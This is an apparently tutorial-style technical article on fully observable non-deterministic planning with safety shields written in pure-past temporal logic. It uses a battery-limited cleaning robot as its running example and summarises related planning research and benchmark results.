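# Shielding in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning

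## What is planning with unpredictable outcomes, and what does a shield add?

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence that uses a model of the world to work out what an agent should do to reach a goal. In its simplest form, classical planning, every action has exactly one result, so a plan can be a list of actions. In fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) planning, an action may have several possible outcomes. The agent cannot choose or predict which one will occur, and it sees the result only after acting. A shield adds a safety condition that must hold at every step of every execution the plan allows.

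The uncertainty may come from the action itself or from events elsewhere. Nau (2012), in *Planning Based on Model Checking*, gives the examples of a gripper that drops its load and a road that turns out to be closed. A FOND model lists the possible outcomes without assigning them probabilities. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024), in *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, give two reasons for omitting probabilities. First, reliable probabilities often do not exist, and a planner that optimises against guessed ones can produce misleading results. Second, in safety-critical work a rare outcome matters as much as a common one. For example, an aircraft designer has to provide for power distribution failures, however rare.

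### States, actions and a cleaning robot

A fluent is a true-or-false fact about the current state, such as "the room is clean", and a state is the set of fluents that are true in it. An action has a precondition, which must be true before the agent can take it, and one or more outcomes, each of which makes some fluents true and others false. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to one member of a set of successor states, *tr*(*s*, *a*). *Recognizing LTLf/PLTLf Goals in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (Pereira, Fuggitti and De Giacomo, 2021) distinguishes FOND planning from classical planning by the size of this set, which is always one in a classical problem but may be larger in a FOND problem.

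We use a small example throughout. A robot has a dock and one room to clean, and its battery holds 5 units. At the start, the robot is docked with a full battery and the room is dirty. The goal is a clean room with the robot docked. The robot has four actions.

| Action | Precondition | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Go | at the dock, battery at least 1 | in the room, battery down by 1 |
| Scrub | in the room, room dirty, battery at least 1 | room clean, battery down by 1; *or* room still dirty, battery down by 1 |
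| Return | in the room, battery at least 1 | at the dock, battery down by 1; *or* at the dock, battery down by 2 |
| Charge | at the dock | battery at 5 |

The battery cannot fall below 0, so if Return uses 2 units when only 1 is left, the robot reaches the dock with 0. The robot cannot wait, so it must keep taking one of these four actions until it reaches the goal. In the room with an empty battery, it can take none of them, so it is stranded.

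Eight fluents describe this world: one for "the robot is docked", one for "the room is clean", and six for the battery levels 0 to 5. Exactly one battery fluent is true at a time, so there are 24 meaningful states. Each can be written as a triple of the robot's location, the room's condition and the battery level. For example, Scrub in (room, dirty, 4) leads to either (room, clean, 3) or (room, dirty, 3).

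### From a list of actions to a policy

A classical planner allowed to pick the outcomes would find the plan Go, Scrub, Return. If the scrub fails, the robot ends up at the dock with the room still dirty and no actions left in its plan. Adding a second Scrub does not fix the plan, because if the first succeeds, the room is no longer dirty and the second is impossible. No fixed list of actions, however long, can guarantee success, since every scrub on it might fail.

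The robot needs a policy, a rule that gives the next action for each situation it may face. *FONDANT* (2026), a paper on a planner of that name, uses the general definition, in which a policy maps the whole history so far to an action that is possible in the current state. Many policies need only the current state and are called memoryless. To execute a policy, the robot observes the state, takes the action the policy gives, and repeats this until the policy gives none.

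Here is a policy for the robot, which can be called the *thorough* one:

- At the dock with the room dirty, Charge if the battery is below 5, otherwise Go.
- In the dirty room, Scrub while at least 2 units are left, and Return on the last unit.
- In the clean room, Return.

A single policy like this allows many executions. Each execution produces a trace, which is the sequence of states the robot passes through. A prefix is any initial part of a trace. If the first scrub works and the trip back uses little energy, the trace has four states. If scrubs keep failing, the robot shuttles between the dock and the room, and the trace can be arbitrarily long.

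The policy depends on full observability. After each Scrub the robot sees whether the room is clean, and after each Return it sees how much charge is left. It learns an action's outcome only after the action is over and has used up charge. *MBP* (Bertoli, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) describes a planner that also handles agents with partial or no observability. An agent that observes nothing needs a fixed sequence of actions that succeeds whatever happens, while one that observes some facts can branch on those. In both cases the planner has to search through belief states, the sets of states the agent might be in, instead of individual states. The cleaning robot has 24 states but more than 16 million such sets.

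### Weak, strong and strong-cyclic solutions

A policy can have several executions, so "the plan reaches the goal" can mean different things. The usual classification of these meanings comes from *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003).

A *weak* solution has at least one execution that reaches the goal. Go, Scrub, Return is a weak solution. *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT* (Geffner and Geffner, 2018) shows how to obtain such plans by replacing each unpredictable action with several predictable ones, one for each outcome. In the altered problem, the agent can choose which outcome occurs, and any classical plan for it is a weak plan for the original.

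A *strong* solution reaches the goal in finitely many steps whatever the outcomes. The cleaning task has no strong solution. The robot cannot choose the outcome of Scrub, so every policy allows an execution in which every Scrub leaves the room dirty. Scrub is the only action that can make the room clean, so the room stays dirty throughout that execution and the goal is never reached.

A *strong-cyclic* solution may retry failed actions. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a policy that can still reach the goal from every state it can reach. The thorough policy meets this definition because it can reach 12 of the 24 states, and from each of them some sequence of outcomes leads to a clean room and a docked robot. After three failed scrubs, the robot is still in the room with 1 unit of charge, which is enough to get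 back, recharge and try again.

But retrying alone does not make a policy strong-cyclic. Suppose a *stubborn* robot goes to the room and scrubs until the room is clean. It arrives with 4 units, and after three failures it uses the last unit on a fourth scrub, which leaves it stranded whether or not that scrub works. This policy is only weak, because a strong-cyclic policy must have a path to the goal from every state it can reach.

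Ghallab and colleagues call a policy "safe" if it is sure to reach the goal. They call strong-cyclic policies "cyclic safe" and strong policies "acyclic safe". This use of "safe" is unrelated to obeying a safety rule.

### Fairness

The thorough policy still allows an execution in which the scrubs fail forever. It counts as a solution only if we rule out that execution by assuming fairness. In *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*, Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2019) define a trace as fair if, whenever an action *a* occurs in a state *s* infinitely often, each possible successor of *s* under *a* follows infinitely often. The endless run of failures is unfair because the robot scrubs in (room, dirty, 4) on every trip and never gets the clean outcome. Fairness remains the standard assumption for strong-cyclic planning, and *Cost-Sensitive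 Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) adopts it in the same form.

Rodriguez and colleagues prove that a policy can still reach the goal from every state it reaches if and only if all its fair traces reach the goal. The first condition implies the second because there are finitely many states, so an infinite trace must visit at least one of them infinitely often. If the trace is fair, it also visits every successor of that state infinitely often, then every successor of those, and so on until it has visited every state the policy can reach from there. Under the first condition, these states include a goal state, so the trace reaches the goal.

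A second notion, stochastic fairness, is easy to confuse with the first. Under it, each outcome has some unknown probability above zero, and the policy must succeed with probability 1. Aminof and colleagues show that the two notions give the same solutions for goals of the form "reach one of these states", but that the solutions can differ for goals about a whole trace. Their counterexamples use a domain with a left, a middle and a right position and a single action, which leads from either side to the middle and from the middle to either side. The trace left, middle, right, middle, repeated forever, is fair by the first definition because both ways out of the middle recur. Yet it never goes left from the middle twice in a row, which a random process would eventually do with probability 1. For the cleaning robot's goal, both notions give the same solutions.

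Fairness is an assumption about the world that the planner cannot check. If the stain is permanent, the robot will scrub until someone switches it off. Even when the assumption is true, it doesn't limit the number of trips. The assumption need not cover every action. Geffner and Geffner's planner accepts problems in which some actions are fair and others are adversarial, meaning that the policy must work for any sequence of their outcomes. In the cleaning task, only Scrub has to be fair. Return always gets the robot to the dock, so the thorough policy would still reach its goal even if an adversary made every trip home cost 2.

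### Adding the rule

We now add the rule that the battery must never be empty, so its level must be at least 1 in every state reached, including the last.

The thorough policy breaks the rule. Suppose the first scrub fails, the second succeeds and the way home costs 2. The battery goes 5, 4, 3, 2, 0. The robot is docked and the room is clean, so this execution is a success by the standards of ordinary FOND planning, but it violates the rule because the battery is at 0 in the last state. The opposite failure is also possible, since a robot that stays at the dock and charges forever keeps its battery full but never cleans anything.

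Reaching a goal and avoiding fail states are separate demands, and neither implies the other. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) treats them as two kinds of task. In a goal-reaching task, the policy must reach a goal, and in a state-avoiding task, it must never meet a fail state on any path, finite or infinite. Shielded FOND planning, which Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Shielded FOND*, combines the two. They took the word "shield" from work on safe reinforcement learning, and they write the shield as a formula in a temporal logic that refers only to the present and the past. A solution must reach the goal, in the strong or the strong-cyclic sense, and every prefix of every trace it can produce must satisfy the shield. One of their test domains is a larger version of the robot example used here, with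 several rooms, a battery, and a cleaning action that may leave the floor dirty.

The cleaning task with its rule has such a solution. A *cautious* robot scrubs once per trip. It reaches the room with 4 units, has 3 after the scrub, and goes home whether or not the room is clean, arriving with 2 or 1. If the room is still dirty, it charges and sets out again. The level never drops below 1, and the robot can still achieve the goal from every state it can reach. It makes more trips than the thorough robot, since three failed scrubs take it three trips instead of one.

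In the definition given by Bonassi and colleagues, a strong-cyclic solution has to reach the goal only on fair traces, but it has to comply with the shield on all traces, fair or not. Requiring compliance only on fair traces would change nothing, because fairness concerns what happens infinitely often, while a breach of the rule happens after finitely many outcomes, and any finite sequence of outcomes can be the beginning of a fair trace. The robot may therefore assume that a scrub will work eventually, but not that it will work before the battery runs out.

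## How is a safety rule written in temporal logic and checked at each step?

The battery rule concerns one state at a time, so we can check it from the battery level alone. Other rules depend on the past. Suppose the robot must not come back from the room until the room is clean. Being at the dock while the room is dirty is then allowed at the start, but violates the rule right after a trip to the room. We need a language that can refer to earlier states to write such a rule, and a planner needs a way to check it at each step without storing the whole history.

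### Pure-past temporal logic

The language used for shields is pure-past linear temporal logic (PPLTL). Its formulas combine fluents with the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (implies), and with two past operators, Y ("yesterday") and S ("since"). *A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety languages* (2022) treats PPLTL as part of a larger logic that also has future operators, which pure-past formulas do not use.

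We evaluate a formula at one instant *i* of a trace *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ. A fluent is true at instant *i* if it is true in the state *s*ᵢ, and the connectives work as usual. The temporal operators have these meanings:

| Formula | Reading | True at instant *i* when |
|---|---|---|
| Y φ | yesterday φ | *i* is at least 1 and φ is true at *i* − 1 |
| φ S ψ | φ since ψ | ψ is true at some instant *k* ≤ *i*, and φ is true at every instant after *k* up to and including *i* |
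| O φ | once φ | φ is true at some instant from 0 to *i* |
| H φ | historically φ | φ is true at every instant from 0 to *i* |

O φ is an abbreviation for *true* S φ, and H φ for ¬O¬φ. A formula is true of a whole trace if it is true at the trace's last instant.

As an example, we use the trace on which the thorough robot drained its battery: (dock, dirty, 5), (room, dirty, 4), (room, dirty, 3), (room, clean, 2), (dock, clean, 0). The fluents *docked* and *clean* mean that the robot is at the dock and that the room is clean, while *full* and *empty* mean battery levels 5 and 0. At the last instant, Y *clean* is true because the room was clean one instant earlier, and H ¬*empty* is false because the battery is now empty. The formula ¬*docked* S *full* is also false at the last instant because the robot is back at the dock. It was true one instant earlier because the battery was full at instant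 0 and the robot had been away from the dock at every instant since.

The first instant, instant 0, has no yesterday, so Y φ is false there for every φ. This makes ¬Y *true* true only at instant 0, so it can mark the start of a trace. Y ¬φ and ¬Y φ have the same truth value from instant 1 on, but at instant 0 Y ¬φ is false and ¬Y φ is true. Some rules need a "weak yesterday", WY φ, which is short for ¬Y ¬φ and is true at instant 0.

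### Why the rule must hold in every prefix

A shield φ must be true of every prefix of a trace, so in effect we evaluate φ at each instant. Checking it only at the end could miss an earlier violation. If the robot reaches the dock with an empty battery and then charges, ¬*empty* is true at the end of the trace, although the battery was empty one state earlier.

This requirement expresses exactly the safety properties that PPLTL can define. Any rule of the form "φ is true of every prefix" is a safety property, because a prefix that violates φ remains a prefix of every longer trace, so every longer trace breaks the rule too. Conversely, let *P* be a safety property and φ a PPLTL formula that is true of exactly the traces that satisfy *P*. If a trace satisfies *P*, so do all its prefixes, because every extension of a prefix that violates *P* also violates *P*. If every prefix of a trace satisfies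 *P*, so does the trace, because it is one of its own prefixes. Requiring φ in every prefix is therefore the same as requiring *P*.

The idea comes from Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli, who in 1990 described a hierarchy of temporal properties of infinite traces, with safety at the lowest level. In *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024) restate this safety class as the set of infinite traces whose non-empty finite prefixes all have a given property. They add that a planning domain, with its preconditions and effects, is a safety rule. *A Cut-Free Sequent Calculus for the Analysis of Finite-Trace Properties* (2025) adapts Manna and Pnueli's method to finite traces.

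PPLTL cannot express some safety properties, such as "the room must be clean at every even-numbered instant". It has the power of first-order logic over finite sequences, which cannot count modulo a number such as two. *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, 2020) reviews a stronger pure-past logic that can express rules like this one. A modeller can also stay with PPLTL and add a fluent to the domain that flips with every action.

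A formula can mean something different as a shield than as a goal. As a goal, O *clean* requires only that the room has been clean at some point. As a shield, it must be true of every prefix, including the one that consists of the initial state alone, so the room must be clean in the initial state.

### The formal problem

Bonassi and colleagues define a shielded FOND problem as a triple ⟨*D*, *G*, φ⟩. The domain *D* consists of the fluents, the actions with their preconditions and outcomes, and the initial state. The goal *G* is a condition on a single state, and the shield φ is a PPLTL formula. In the cleaning task, *D* contains the robot's four actions and its starting position, *G* is *clean* ∧ *docked*, and φ is ¬*empty*.

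A policy π is a shield-compliant strong solution if it meets two conditions:

1. Every trace that π can produce is finite and ends in a state where *G* is true.
2. Every prefix of every trace that π can produce satisfies φ.

A shield-compliant strong-cyclic solution, such as the cautious robot's policy, must meet the first condition only on traces that are fair in the stochastic sense, but it must still meet the second on all traces.

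Condition 2 also covers the initial state. If φ is false there, the problem has no solution, however harmless the actions are.

### Four kinds of rule

Bonassi and colleagues tested their planners with four kinds of shield. The formulas below, simplified to leave out room names, come from their cleaning domain, in which each room has several floor tiles.

| Kind | Rule | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Keep at least two levels of battery | ¬*level1* |
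| Precedence | Clean tile *y* strictly before tile *x* | *clean*(*x*) → Y O *clean*(*y*) |
| Precondition | Do not leave a room until all its tiles are clean | (*outside* ∧ Y *at-entry*) → *all-clean* |
| Interval | Be fully charged at least once every four states | *full* ∨ Y *full* ∨ YY *full* ∨ YYY *full* |

A simple shield has no temporal operator. The formula ¬*level1* is enough to keep two levels in reserve if the battery falls one level at a time. It would not be enough for the robot in our example, whose trip home may use 2 units at once.

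In the precedence rule, O *clean*(*y*) by itself would let both tiles become clean at the same time. The Y in front moves the condition back one step, so *y* must have been clean in some earlier state. Repeating the formula for pairs of tiles forces a complete order in which the tiles become clean.

The left side of the precondition rule picks out an event, which is a change between two consecutive states. The robot is outside now and was at the room's entry point one state ago, so it has just left. Without the Y part, the formula would forbid the robot to be outside at all while the room is dirty, even before its first visit. The rule from the start of this section has the same form:

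(*docked* ∧ Y ¬*docked*) → *clean*

This *no-return rule* is violated when the robot is at the dock, was in the room one state earlier, and the room is still dirty. At the start the robot is docked and the room is dirty, but this does not count as a return, because there is no earlier state and so Y ("yesterday") ¬*docked* is false. If we wrote ¬Y *docked* instead, the start would count as a return, and the shield would fail before the robot did anything.

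The interval rule has the opposite problem, because its three Y parts are all false at the first instant and the robot therefore has to start with a full battery. To allow a grace period, a designer can replace the last part, YYY *full*, with WY WY WY *full*, which is true at instants 0, 1 and 2 and equivalent to the original from instant 3 on. Our robot starts with a full battery at instant 0, and the cautious policy only just obeys the interval rule. The robot goes out, scrubs and returns by instant 3, and if the scrub failed, the battery is charged again at instant 4. A second scrub on the same trip would break the rule.

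### Tracking a formula without storing the history

A planner's states describe only the present, so a formula about the past can't be evaluated from a state alone. *FOND Planning for Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic Goals* (Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding a few true-or-false facts to each state is enough to evaluate it. Storing the entire history would also work, but it would give the planner infinitely many situations to consider. The method was developed for goals, and the 2024 work on shields reuses it.

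The method begins by rewriting the formula so that everything it needs from the past is exactly one step old. The key is an equivalence for "since":

φ S ψ ≡ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ Y(φ S ψ))

"φ since ψ" is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and "φ since ψ" was true one instant ago. Applying this rule throughout a formula leaves only fluents of the current state and subformulas that begin with Y, combined by Boolean operators. The same rule covers "once" and "historically". O φ becomes φ ∨ Y O φ, and H φ becomes φ ∧ ¬Y O ¬φ, meaning that φ is true now and has not been false before. The rewriting takes time linear in the length of the formula.

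Each subformula that begins with Y then gets a monitor fluent, an added fluent that stores whether the subformula is true in the current state. All monitor fluents are false in the initial state, because every "yesterday" is false at the first instant. A formula needs at most as many monitor fluents as it has subformulas. The precedence rule needs one, for Y O *clean*(*y*). The interval rule needs three, for Y *full*, YY *full* and YYY *full*. At each step, Y *full* takes the previous value of *full*, YY *full* takes that of Y *full*, and YYY *full* takes that of YY *full*.

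To evaluate the formula, the method uses axioms. In planning, an axiom is a rule that derives the truth of an extra predicate from the current state. Every subformula φ gets a predicate val(φ) and an axiom that defines it. For a fluent, val is the fluent's own value. For a formula Y φ it is the value of the monitor fluent. For φ S ψ, the axiom copies the equivalence above, with the monitor fluent in place of the part about yesterday:

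val(φ S ψ) ← val(ψ) ∨ (val(φ) ∧ "Y(φ S ψ)")

The quotation marks show that "Y(φ S ψ)" is now a stored fact like any other fluent. Negation and conjunction carry over directly.

To keep the monitors up to date, the method adds the same effects to every outcome of every action. If val(φ) is true in the state before the action, the monitor "Y φ" becomes true, and otherwise it becomes false. The new value depends only on the state the agent is leaving, not on the action or its outcome, so the method works as well with unpredictable actions as with predictable ones.

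This example applies the method to *a* S *b* over a trace of four states. The formula needs one monitor fluent, "Y(*a* S *b*)".

| Instant | *a* | *b* | Monitor "Y(*a* S *b*)" | val(*a* S *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | true | false | true, because *b* is true |
| 1 | true | false | true | true, because *a* and the monitor are true |
| 2 | false | false | true | false, because neither *a* nor *b* is true |
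| 3 | true | false | false | false, because the monitor is false |

Each entry in the monitor column is the value in the last column of the row above. The original fluents have the same values at instants 1 and 3, but *a* S *b* is true at instant 1 and false at instant 3, and only the monitor's value distinguishes them. As a shield, *a* S *b* requires *b* in the initial state and at least one of *a* and *b* in every later state. The trace above violates this requirement at instant 2.

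The no-return rule needs no rewriting because its only temporal operator is already Y. Its single monitor fluent, "Y ¬*docked*", stores whether the robot was in the room one state ago. Suppose the robot goes out, fails to clean the room, returns using 1 unit and charges.

| Instant | State | Monitor "Y ¬*docked*" | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (dock, dirty, 5) | false | true |
| 1 | (room, dirty, 4) | false | true |
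| 2 | (room, dirty, 3) | true | true |
| 3 | (dock, dirty, 2) | true | false |
| 4 | (dock, dirty, 5) | false | true |

If the scrub had worked, instant 2 would have been (room, clean, 3). The monitor value would have been the same, because both outcomes of Scrub start from the same state. The robot would then have returned without breaking the rule.

The formula is true again at instant 4, but the trace has still violated the shield because the prefix ending at instant 3 does not satisfy the formula. The monitors evaluate the formula only at the current instant, so the planner has to ensure separately that the formula never becomes false, for example by restricting the agent's actions.

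In this small domain, a modeller could do without the monitor. The robot is docked with less than a full battery only when it has just returned, so ¬(*docked* ∧ ¬*full* ∧ ¬*clean*) would forbid the same behaviour. This works only by coincidence and would fail if the robot could wait at the dock without charging. The general method does not require the modeller to find such a formula.

Induction along the trace shows that the tracking is correct. At instant 0, the monitors are all false, which is correct. If the monitors are correct at some instant, the axioms give the correct value of every subformula at that instant, and the update copies those values into the monitors for the next instant. So val(φ) is true in the current state exactly when φ is true of the trace so far.

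The extended problem is an ordinary FOND problem whose size grows linearly with the domain and with the formula. A planner can solve it with a memoryless policy. When translated back to the original domain, the policy uses the monitor fluents as memory, which is a single bit for the no-return rule.

### The method as a tool

The 2023 paper by Bonassi and colleagues also describes a version without axioms, because some FOND planners cannot handle them. This version puts the rewritten formulas directly into the conditions of the monitor updates, so its size grows with the square of the formula's length instead of linearly. That growth is manageable in theory, but in practice the planners had trouble preprocessing the long conditions. The paper therefore moves all the updates into one dummy action, "check", which has to occur before each real action.

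Both versions are included in whitemech's free tool *Plan4Past*. It takes a domain file and a problem file in PDDL, the standard input language of planners, along with a PPLTL formula. One of its example formulas, `ontable_c & O(on_b_a)`, requires block *c* to be on the table at the end and block *b* to have been on block *a* at some point. The tool writes a new pair of PDDL files with the monitors built in, which any planner that supports the required features can solve. Plan4Past treats the formula as a goal that must be true at the end of the trace, so using a shield φ means adding H φ to the goal.

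### Looking forward or looking back

Planning researchers more often write temporal rules in LTLf, linear temporal logic over finite traces. Its operators refer to the future: X ("next"), U ("until"), F ("eventually") and G ("always"). We evaluate an LTLf formula at the first instant of a trace, looking forward, and a PPLTL formula at the last instant, looking back.

LTLf and PPLTL define the same sets of finite traces, so they can express the same rules. LTLf could also be used for shields. *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (Zhu and De Giacomo, 2023) cites an earlier theorem that every safety property definable in first-order logic is equivalent to some LTLf formula required to hold in all prefixes. The argument for using PPLTL is that it requires less computation.

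One measure of how much computation a formula may require is the size of the smallest deterministic finite automaton that recognises it. Such an automaton reads a trace one state at a time, is always in exactly one of its internal states, and accepts or rejects the trace when it ends. For a formula of length *n*, the automaton may need on the order of 2ⁿ internal states if the formula is in PPLTL, but 2 to the power 2ⁿ if it is in LTLf. Ignoring constants, a formula of length 10 gives about a thousand states in PPLTL and a number of states with over 300 digits in LTLf. These are worst cases, and many formulas have far smaller automata.

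The tracking method explains the smaller figure. With *k* monitor fluents there are at most 2ᵏ combinations of values, and the current combination and state determine the next combination. The monitors are in effect a deterministic automaton, and the planner builds only the part that its search reaches. For a future formula, each step can create obligations, such as "*b* must still happen", and there may be several ways to meet them. Each run of a non-deterministic automaton follows one of these ways, so the automaton's states are sets of obligations, of which there are about 2ⁿ. A deterministic automaton has only one run, which must keep track of every set that is still possible, so its states are sets of sets. De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti (2022) explain in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* that, given the trace so far, an LTLf formula depends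 on all possible continuations, while a PPLTL formula depends only on what has already happened.

A non-deterministic automaton is enough for classical planning, because the planner chooses the whole trace in advance and can choose the automaton's guesses along with it. In FOND planning, an unexpected outcome can make a guess about the future wrong, so the planner needs the deterministic automaton or something equivalent. The exponential gap between the two logics carries over to the complexity of planning.

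In 2023, Bonassi and colleagues tested whether the gap matters in practice. They compared Plan4Past with a tool that builds the automaton for an equivalent LTLf goal, on problems about stacking blocks, delivering coffee and operating planetary rovers. They wrote the past versions by hand and checked that each had the same minimal automaton as its LTLf counterpart. All the tools solved the 43 existing problems easily. Of 290 larger ones, Plan4Past without axioms solved 209 and the automaton tool solved 123, both using the planner PRP. Plan4Past with axioms solved 116, but it ran on a different, slower planner, so that result is weak evidence about the encoding itself.

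The automaton tool did better where the automaton was small. It solved all 40 rover problems whose goal was to complete at least one of several tasks, while Plan4Past without axioms solved 37. The monitors are built from the way a formula is written, so a long formula with a simple meaning doesn't get a simpler monitor. All these tests used goals, not shields, and most of the formulas were easy to write in either logic.

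### Translating future rules into past ones

Someone who already has a rule in LTLf may want its PPLTL equivalent. For many common patterns the translation is short. De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti list equivalents for two widely used collections: the trajectory constraints of PDDL3, a version of the planning language, and the templates of DECLARE, a language for business processes. Here are four of them:

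| Rule | LTLf | PPLTL |
|---|---|---|
| *a* is always true | G *a* | H *a* |
| Whenever *a* occurs, *b* occurs then or later | G(*a* → F *b*) | ¬(¬*b* S (*a* ∧ ¬*b*)) |
| *b* never occurs together with *a* or after it | G(*a* → ¬F *b*) | H(*b* → ¬O *a*) |
| *b* occurs only right after *a* | G(X *b* → *a*) ∧ ¬*b* | H(*b* → Y *a*) |

In the last row, the future version needs an extra ¬*b* to forbid *b* at the first instant. The past version already forbids it, because Y *a* is false at that instant. A formula used as a shield doesn't need the outer H, because a shield has to hold at every instant anyway.

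The rule in the second row is not a safety property, because a *b* that comes after an *a* can still satisfy it. Its PPLTL version is correct as a goal, but as a shield it would require *b* to be true at every instant when *a* is, because the prefix ending at that instant must already satisfy the formula.

Outside such patterns, translating between LTLf and PPLTL can make a formula much longer. The best known general algorithms can produce a formula whose length is triply exponential in that of the original, in either direction. Aminof and colleagues note that the growth is at least exponential in the worst case both ways. PPLTL's smaller automata don't help with a rule that becomes enormous in past form, so De Giacomo and colleagues recommend PPLTL for properties that can be stated briefly in terms of the past. Many safety rules can be stated this way ("do not do *x* unless *y* has happened").

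*An optimal pastification algorithm for LTL[X, F] and LTL[X,G]* (Artale, Geatti and colleagues, 2026) reduces the time needed to translate some future rules into past form. Its algorithm translates two fragments of LTL, the version of the logic for infinite traces, in singly exponential time. One fragment allows only "next" and "eventually". The other allows only "next" and "always" and can express only safety properties. For the second fragment, the output has the form G α, which means that the pure-past formula α holds at every instant, so α can serve directly as a shield. For example, "whenever the battery is at 2, the robot must be docked in the next state" is G(*level2* → X *docked*) in future form. In past form it is G(Y *level2* → *docked*), and the shield is Y *level2* → *docked*.

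The algorithm rewrites a formula from the viewpoint of the latest instant it refers to. If one condition applies *i* steps ahead and another applies *j* steps ahead, with *j* > *i*, the algorithm combines them into a single condition at the later instant and puts *j* − *i* "yesterdays" in front of the earlier part. After repeating this step, it arranges the remaining "eventually" operators in a tree that shows which must come after which, and reads the past formula off the tree. For rules with "always", it negates the formula, translates the result and negates the translation. Some formulas in these fragments have only exponentially long equivalents in the corresponding past fragments, so no algorithm can do fundamentally better.

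When Artale and colleagues ran their implementation on randomly generated formulas from the "eventually" fragment, the output usually grew exponentially with the size of the input. Hand-written rules tend to be shorter and more regular than random ones, so this test may overstate the growth for them.

Many safety rules fall outside the fragment with "next" and "always", including some that need an operator like "until" or "since". For safety formulas in general, the best known method is still triply exponential. It builds an automaton of doubly exponential size, splits it into a chain of simple automata, which adds another exponential blowup, and turns the chain into a formula. Artale and colleagues know of no implementation. They conjecture that a singly exponential method for the general case is unlikely to exist, because for certain formulas they see no way to avoid listing every order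 in which *n* events can occur.

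## Why is a safety rule harder to enforce when actions can have several outcomes?

Monitor fluents let a planner evaluate a shield in any state, but the planner still has to find a way of acting that never makes the shield false. If every action has exactly one outcome, it needs to find only one trace that obeys the rule, but if actions can have several outcomes, a policy allows many traces, and all of them have to obey the rule.

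### When outcomes are certain

Suppose scrubbing always works and the trip home always uses 1 unit of battery. The plan Go, Scrub, Return then produces a single trace, with battery levels 5, 4, 3 and 2. Checking that trace is enough to show that the plan complies, because the battery is never empty.

The planning language PDDL has had operators for such rules since its third version, which Gerevini and Long (2006) describe in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*. A plan is valid if the single sequence of states it generates satisfies the goal and every strict constraint. A valid plan may violate preferences, but it incurs a penalty. A modeller can write strict constraints into the domain itself. For this, Gerevini and Long have in mind rules such as legal requirements, which every valid plan must respect even though they are not physical limits.

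| PDDL3 constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| always φ | φ is true in every state |
| at-most-once φ | φ is true during at most one unbroken stretch of states |
| sometime-before φ ψ | whenever φ is true, ψ was true in some earlier state |
| sometime φ | φ is true in at least one state |
| sometime-after φ ψ | whenever φ is true, ψ is true then or later |
| within *t* φ | φ is true at some point no later than time *t* |

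The battery rule is "always ¬*empty*". PDDL3 has no operator for the previous state, so it cannot express the no-return rule directly. For a plan that stops as soon as it reaches the goal, "at-most-once ¬*docked*" has the same effect, because a robot that may make only one trip must finish cleaning before it returns to the dock.

*On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) divides these constraints into two classes. If a partial plan violates one of the first three in the table, no continuation can repair the violation, so a planner can discard the plan at once. "Sometime" and "sometime-after" act as intermediate goals, which a later step may still achieve. The division does not cover "within", which sets a deadline.

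For each action, the tool TCORE works out when the action would break a constraint of the first class, and adds the negation of that condition to the action's precondition. In the predictable version of the cleaning task, Return empties the battery exactly when 1 unit is left, so its precondition becomes "battery at least 2". Paired with an ordinary classical planner, TCORE solved 311 of 416 test problems, while the next best method, which used automata, solved 235.

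In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) study a simpler kind of rule called an avoid condition, a formula without temporal operators that must be false in every state of the plan. In the robot example, the avoid condition is *empty*. The obvious method is to search for a plan as usual and discard every state in which the condition is true. Steinmetz and colleagues add methods that also recognise some states from which the robot can't reach the goal without making the condition true.

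One of these methods looks for traps. A trap here is a set of states that a plan cannot leave without making the avoid condition true, and in which any goal state already violates the rule. In the predictable cleaning task, the two states in which the robot is in the room with 1 unit of battery left form a trap. Scrubbing or returning would use the last unit, so every way out empties the battery.

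Recognising such states helped most when no compliant plan existed. By discarding states that violated the rule, the planner solved 271 of 573 solvable problems, and the best trap methods raised this only to 279. Of 290 unsolvable problems, the number it could prove unsolvable rose from 83 to 139. In three of the test domains, the only hopeless states were those that already violated the rule, so looking further ahead could not help. Steinmetz and colleagues suggest non-deterministic planning as a possible next step.

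### Every outcome counts

We now restore the unpredictable outcomes and shrink the robot's battery from 5 units to 4. If everything goes well, the battery level on a trip with one scrub drops from 4 to 3, 2 and then 1. The trip ends with the room clean and the robot docked, and the battery is never empty.

No policy can guarantee this result. The robot reaches the room with at most 3 units and must scrub at least once on the trip that finishes the job, so it starts home with at most 2, and Return may use both. With capacity 5, the robot has one more unit at every stage, and the cautious policy works.

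| Capacity | On arrival in the room | After one scrub | Back at the dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 or 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 or 1 |

A robot with capacity *C* can do at most *C* − 4 scrubs per trip, because it needs 1 unit for the way out and up to 2 for the way home, and it must always keep 1 unused. If the way home were certain to take only 1 unit, the robot could do *C* − 3 scrubs.

A planner can miss this if it lets the agent choose the outcomes, as in the method for finding weak plans. *Non-Deterministic Planning with Temporally Extended Goals* (Camacho, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2017) calls this change to the problem "determinization". A classical planner given the determinized capacity-4 task would select "Return for 1 unit" and report a compliant plan. *Automata-Theoretic Foundations of FOND Planning for LTLf and LDLf Goals* (De Giacomo and Rubin, 2018) calls this kind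 of non-determinism "angelic", because the outcome always favours the agent. A policy has to cope with the "devilish" kind, in which the outcome may be the worst one for the agent.

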